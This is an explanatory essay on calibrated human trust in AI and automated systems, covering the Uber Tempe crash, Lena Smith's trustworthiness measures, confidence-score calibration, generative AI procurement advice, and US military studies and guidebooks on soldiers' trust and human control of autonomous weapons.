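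The death of Elaine Herzberg shows that people may not watch the road even when that is their job. An Uber test car struck her on March 18, 2018, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. An alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any handover.

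The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators poorly, and not guarding against the complacency that automation can produce. These findings are evidence on the problem Smith studies, independent of her own work. The operator had the means of ultimate control, a steering wheel and a brake, but Uber had not done enough to make sure that operators stayed ready to use them.

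### Beyond calibrated trust

In both talks, Smith cites a 2002 paper in which Dekker and Woods argue that how to make people and automation get along is a more pressing question than how to divide the work between them. This aim is broader than calibrated trust, because a driver may know exactly how often a car makes mistakes and still not know what it is about to do or how to redirect it.

The National Academies report of 2022 also argues that calibration alone is not enough, because calibrating trust makes no difference when a person and a machine struggle with the same cases, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' study. If the person in the invented example were also right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, knowing about the fog would give them no reason to choose their own judgment over the aid's. The report adds that it can make sense to rely on a machine that does a task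 worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important.

The committee also questions Smith's single scale from distrust to overtrust. It suggests that distrust may be a separate state, in which a person looks for signs of danger. For example, a soldier may know that a navigation system is very accurate but suspect that an enemy has hacked it, and evidence of its past accuracy would not remove that suspicion.

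The committee wants researchers to look beyond transparency and do more work on directability, the ability of people and machines to influence each other's behavior. This is close to Smith's advice to make systems easy to direct. But it goes further than her demand for human control, because the machine could also direct the person, for instance by stopping a tired driver from speeding up.

Shneiderman argues that more automation need not reduce human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and says designers should often aim for high levels of both. A phone camera, for example, adjusts focus and exposure automatically, but the user chooses the picture and can touch the screen to change the focus. This supports Smith's hope that people can benefit from capable machines without giving up control of them.

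However, Smith wants systems to be "effective team players", while Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should support human activities. This difference matters most if talk of teamwork leads people to think that a machine shares their goals or some of their responsibility. Smith said in 2020 that a computer cannot bear responsibility, so they agree on that point.

Shneiderman is also more willing to leave some life-and-death actions to machines. Airbags, pacemakers and some defensive weapons have to act before a person can intervene, so he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use. He also warns against too much human control. His example is aircraft that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the plane is on the ground, because a pilot with an unrestricted override could make a fatal mistake.

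Many of his examples of high automation with high control, such as cameras, elevators and dishwashers, give people time to correct a mistake. He acknowledges that the two are harder to combine in cars and aircraft, and that researchers still need objective measures of human control. Without them, a company could claim high human control simply because its product has an off switch.

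## 2023 to 2026: measuring trustworthiness, and soldiers' trust in weapons

People can calibrate their trust in a system only if they have good evidence of what it can do. In the slides for *Letting Go of the Numbers*, her keynote at a conference on pattern recognition, Smith (2024) accepts that developers have to measure a system's accuracy, robustness and speed. They also need to measure its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and its recall (the share of real cases that it catches). She calls such measures necessary but "not adequate".

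Her first example is an overnight flight from the United States to Rome. The plane landed more than 20 minutes early and burned less fuel, but the passengers ate late, slept less and had an uncomfortable night. An airline could also measure lost sleep, so the example shows only that a company can choose the wrong measures, not that numbers cannot capture what passengers care about.

A more convincing example comes from fairness research led by her SEI colleague Anusha Sinha. An image classifier correctly labeled pictures of a balance beam, but it gave a horizontal bar the same label. It had presumably learned to recognize something else in the pictures, such as the gym. Right answers reached for the wrong reason still count as correct in an accuracy score. In Smith's high-stakes version, software finds that "Carol" was in town during a protest and concludes that she organized it.

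Smith also writes that trust should not be the default, because systems fail, enemies tamper with data, the weather changes and operators get tired. But on her own scale, refusing to trust a capable system is also a mistake. Her advice therefore makes most sense if it means that a system's makers should provide evidence of what it can do before anyone relies on it.

### Five measures of trustworthiness

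In the abstract of *Letting Go of the Numbers*, Smith argues that trust is too complex, transient and personal to measure easily, but that a system's trustworthiness can be measured. Her slides list five measures: fairness, likelihood of failure, explainability, usability and usage. She doesn't give a formula for combining them or a passing score.

Fairness is about who suffers from a system's biases. Smith thinks removing all bias is impossible. Deleting obvious details such as gender or zip code can make bias harder to track, because other data may still reveal those details.

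Explainability concerns how a system reaches its decisions. Smith credits the research on it to Violet Turri of the SEI's Trust Lab. An explanation might show a developer that the classifier was basing its decision on the gym and not the beam. It may help an operator less, since in one of the experiments described above, explanations led people to rely more on an AI's wrong predictions.

Usability depends on who the user is. Smith gives the example of a system that identifies the spotted lanternfly, an insect, and asks whether a scientist or a grocer will use it. She also asks which stages of the insect's life the data cover. A system trained only on adult lanternflies might be easy for a grocer to use but miss young ones.

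Usage is what people do with the system, and developers can record it automatically. Like reliance, it does not always reflect trust. For example, soldiers may use a poor system because an officer ordered them to. If a company treated high usage as proof of trustworthiness, overtrust would make its system look more trustworthy.

Usage and likelihood of failure are both largely numerical, so Smith still accepts some numbers. Her closing slide recommends letting go of only "some of" the numbers. Her best argument for qualitative evidence is that a developer may be able to tell from numbers that people have stopped using a system, but not why or how to fix it. The developer can learn this by watching people work and talking to them.

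Smith's abstract describes calibrated trust as confidence that matches users' "real-time perceptions of trustworthiness", wording she takes from a 2023 SEI article she co-wrote. By that definition, the crew of the Royal Majesty had calibrated trust, because they mistakenly thought the ship's chart was trustworthy and trusted it accordingly. A few lines later, she describes calibrated trust as a true understanding of the system's capabilities and limitations, which does exclude the crew's mistake.

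### What to do with a confidence score

Smith explains likelihood of failure using two cars that a computer vision system detected, one with a confidence of 0.2203 and the other with 0.9637. She recommends focusing on the car on the right, apparently the one with the higher score, and using additional resources to confirm. She credits the underlying research on uncertainty to Eric Heim, also of the SEI.

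An operator should neither treat the low-scoring detection as a car nor dismiss it, but could point another sensor at it or ask an analyst to look. The high-scoring detection deserves attention first, though how much checking it needs depends on what the operator plans to do.

The confidence scores are useful for this only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. About 22 of every 100 detections that such a model scores near 0.22 are correct, as are about 96 of every 100 that it scores near 0.96. Calibrated trust concerns the person rather than the model, but a person who believes a badly calibrated score will probably trust the system too much or too little.

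With a well-calibrated model, the operator can work out when a second look is worthwhile, if a second look always settles the question. The low-scoring detection has a 22.03% chance of being a real car, so an operator who would otherwise ignore it should check when missing a real car would be more than about 4.5 times as bad as the effort and delay of checking (1 ÷ 0.2203). The high-scoring detection has a 3.63% chance of being wrong, so an operator who would otherwise act on it should check when acting on a false detection would be more than about 27.5 times as bad as checking (1 ÷ 0.0363). Someone about to fire a weapon should almost never skip that second check, though someone counting traffic could.

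If only 70% of the detections scored near 0.96 are correct in fog, an operator who expects about four mistakes in 100 will get 30. Checking is then worthwhile if the harm from a mistake is more than about 3.3 times the burden of the check, but the operator can't tell this from a score of 0.9637. The four decimal places may even make the score look more reliable than it is.

Developers can test a model's calibration by collecting many detections with similar scores and counting how many were right. The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. According to Smith, Heim's research lists ways conditions can change, including failing sensors, unnoticed biases, altered data pipelines, rare events and new kinds of objects. Smith (2025) recalled in *Augmenting Intelligence* that the SEI had this problem with a vision system that had learned to identify tanks in a lush green landscape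 and was not useful in a desert.

Good calibration is also not enough. A model that scores every detection 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an operator choose which detections to check. A model may also correctly give a high score to a car detection but have no information about who is inside.

### Generative AI and tests by users

Confidence scores may be of little help to people deciding when to use generative AI. In an interview recorded in 2023, Smith told UX Podcast that people can begin to build calibrated trust when they understand what a system can do in their context and "know what the edges are". Those limits can be hard to see with generative AI, because the same program may do one task very well and another badly.

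Her keynote abstract illustrates this with a colleague called Robin, who has had good results from generative AI and therefore uses it to retrieve specific wording. It does this badly, and Robin may then stop using it even where it would help. Robin first trusts the system too much and then too little, both times by generalizing from one experience to tasks for which it is poor evidence. Lee and See would call this a lack of specificity.

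The latest statement found from Smith is her May 2025 paper for US Navy teams that buy AI systems. In it, she writes that generative AI can be exceedingly helpful, but does not reliably retrieve specific data and is unlikely to produce the same output twice. She considers large language models excellent for chatbots and generating content but a poor choice for forecasting. Her advice on forecasting is out of date as a general rule, because AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from professionals by summer 2026, as described above. Her advice to test a system on the buyer's own task has held up better, because it does not depend on a fixed list of what AI can do.

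The paper also proposes a purchasing test based on her preference for qualitative evidence. Vendors give the intended users a working system or a realistic prototype to try in their normal workplace. After a short introduction, the users should be able to do the main tasks, interpret the output and tell whether the system is working properly. If they cannot, or if the system seems untrustworthy to them, the Navy should drop it and try another.

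Smith calls this test "subjective by design", because users typically discover AI failures and she wants them to do so before the Navy spends its money. The test would catch a confusing display or a system that does not fit the job. But users might approve an unreliable system because it is pleasant to use, or reject a capable one because its screen is ugly. In her paper, Smith partly guards against this by telling buyers to measure how well the current process performs, which requires some numbers, and to require the new system to do at least as well.

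She also warns that a system whose output needs extra fact-checking may be unsuitable when decisions are urgent or answers have to be correct. Human checks therefore can't always make up for an unreliable system.

Her most serious examples of what overtrust can cause include a lawyer's use of ChatGPT for case research and the fatal crash involving Uber, her former employer. Yet she writes that her purchasing advice is not appropriate for extremely high-risk systems such as robots and weapons. The US defense department was developing other methods for those.

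### A center for measuring trust in military AI

The SEI and the department launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. There were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. CaTE is meant to develop such standards and help the department ensure that systems are safe, reliable and trustworthy before it gives them to troops. Slides by Sablon (2025), a defense department official, describe bringing testing, research and purchasing together for this purpose.

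There is no good evidence that Smith had a role in CaTE, and the university's announcement doesn't mention one, though both were at the SEI and worked on very similar subjects.

In April 2025, CaTE published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote it, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). It covers both the weapon's trustworthiness and the operator's trust, so evaluators have to consider the person as well as the machine, as Smith wants. Unlike the guidebook, Smith's paper on buying AI, which appeared less than a month later, excluded weapons.

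Evaluators also have to be clear about what they are measuring. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) offer working definitions of trust and trustworthiness for people who test AI systems, and try to dispel confusion and myths about trust. They focus on how people develop trust because they consider trustworthiness alone too centered on technology.

### What 114 soldiers could reveal

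The Army's part of CaTE put some of this into practice. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected from 114 soldiers at six kinds of events. Most of the soldiers were infantry, and the systems included armed drones and four-legged robots.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Fought two imaginary battles, first without robots and then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
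| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and armed robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Took part in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a robot and AI planning tools in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire tests | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or trained with an armed robot (6) |

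The researchers used questionnaires throughout and held focus groups at some events. They also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after mock battles, recording them with body cameras and microphones as they planned missions, used the machines and discussed what had happened. Recordings like these could supply the kind of evidence Smith wants. They could show, for example, that a soldier who gave a drone four out of five on a form still sent someone to check everything it reported.

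The team wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones came mostly from civilians or from young troops with little field experience. The team asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying hidden, providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures trust well, those groups should correspond to recognizable parts of trust. The analysis produced four factors. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was dangerous or negligent, and another how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was odd because it consisted of positive questions about trust that counted negatively.

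Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust. They thought this might be partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once. The three events they analyzed involved only 67 soldiers, which may be another reason for caution.

The live-fire drone tests ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers aligned its sights and completed a round of practice. The team called the broken drones an important data point on trust. If the soldiers trusted the drones less afterward, they were probably right to.

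The defense department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, which the team quotes, aims to "ensure warfighter trust". A program that tries to raise trust may treat a drop as a failure, even though calibrated trust should fall when the equipment deserves less of it.

To find out whether soldiers' trust was calibrated, the researchers would have to compare it with how well the same device performed the same task. Questionnaires before and after training can show that trust changed, but not whether it ended up at the right level. Even with a valid questionnaire, nobody knows which score out of five is right for a drone that hits its target 70% of the time. The researchers could ask soldiers to predict how often the drone will hit. If soldiers expected eight hits in ten drops and the drone hit five times, they trusted it too much.

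Two parts of the study come closer to testing calibration. In the virtual environment, the team measured soldiers' trust, performance and reliance on the equipment. In the live-fire drone tests, it assigned the 18 soldiers to three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. If trust was lowest in the group whose drones did worst, it at least fell when performance was poor. But the groups were small, and the paper reports no trust scores because the team was still collecting and analyzing data.

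The paper cites Smith's 2019 framework only in a list of publications about trust, and the study does not test it. The drones dropped practice rounds on stationary targets. Soldiers who trust a drone in those conditions may not trust it near civilians or under attack, when much more is at stake.

### Testing for human control

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) advises on testing military machines that act physically on their own. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, the kind of system Smith's purchasing advice suits best.

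Like Smith, the department treats trust as personal and trustworthiness as a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. It puts effective performance first, then adds qualities such as safety, security and reliability. People should be able to understand the system, and to control it when any of these qualities fails. The system should also report problems that it cannot handle. Testers should establish the conditions in which the system works, those in which it fails and those in which its performance is unknown.

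The department does not require constant human control. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves or rejects each recommendation, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in when necessary. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts without oversight. A system may switch among all three during a mission, so the department wants testers to examine those transitions. They should also test what happens when the system expects a person to intervene and nobody does. Such a test could have exposed the danger in Uber's car, which depended on an operator who was looking at a phone.

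This goes further than Smith's requirement that people be able to override a system, because testers have to find out whether the override works in practice. The department also differs from Smith on responsibility. She wanted the soldier to make the grave decision and answer for it, while the department writes that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It warns that an operator facing an incoming missile may have no time to respond, or may blindly trust or refuse to trust the system. In those cases, having a person there would add little real judgment.

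Its guidebook also warns against reducing trust or control to a score. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a contractor had to show that operators overrode a weapon in 5% of cases, it could train them to reach that rate without improving their decisions. The department acknowledges that its measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet comprehensive or mature.

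Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argues that policymakers should define appropriate human judgment throughout an engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Testers could therefore examine what a commander knew about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's limits before launching it. A weapon with a working off switch could fail such a test if the commander had launched it without knowing that civilians were nearby.
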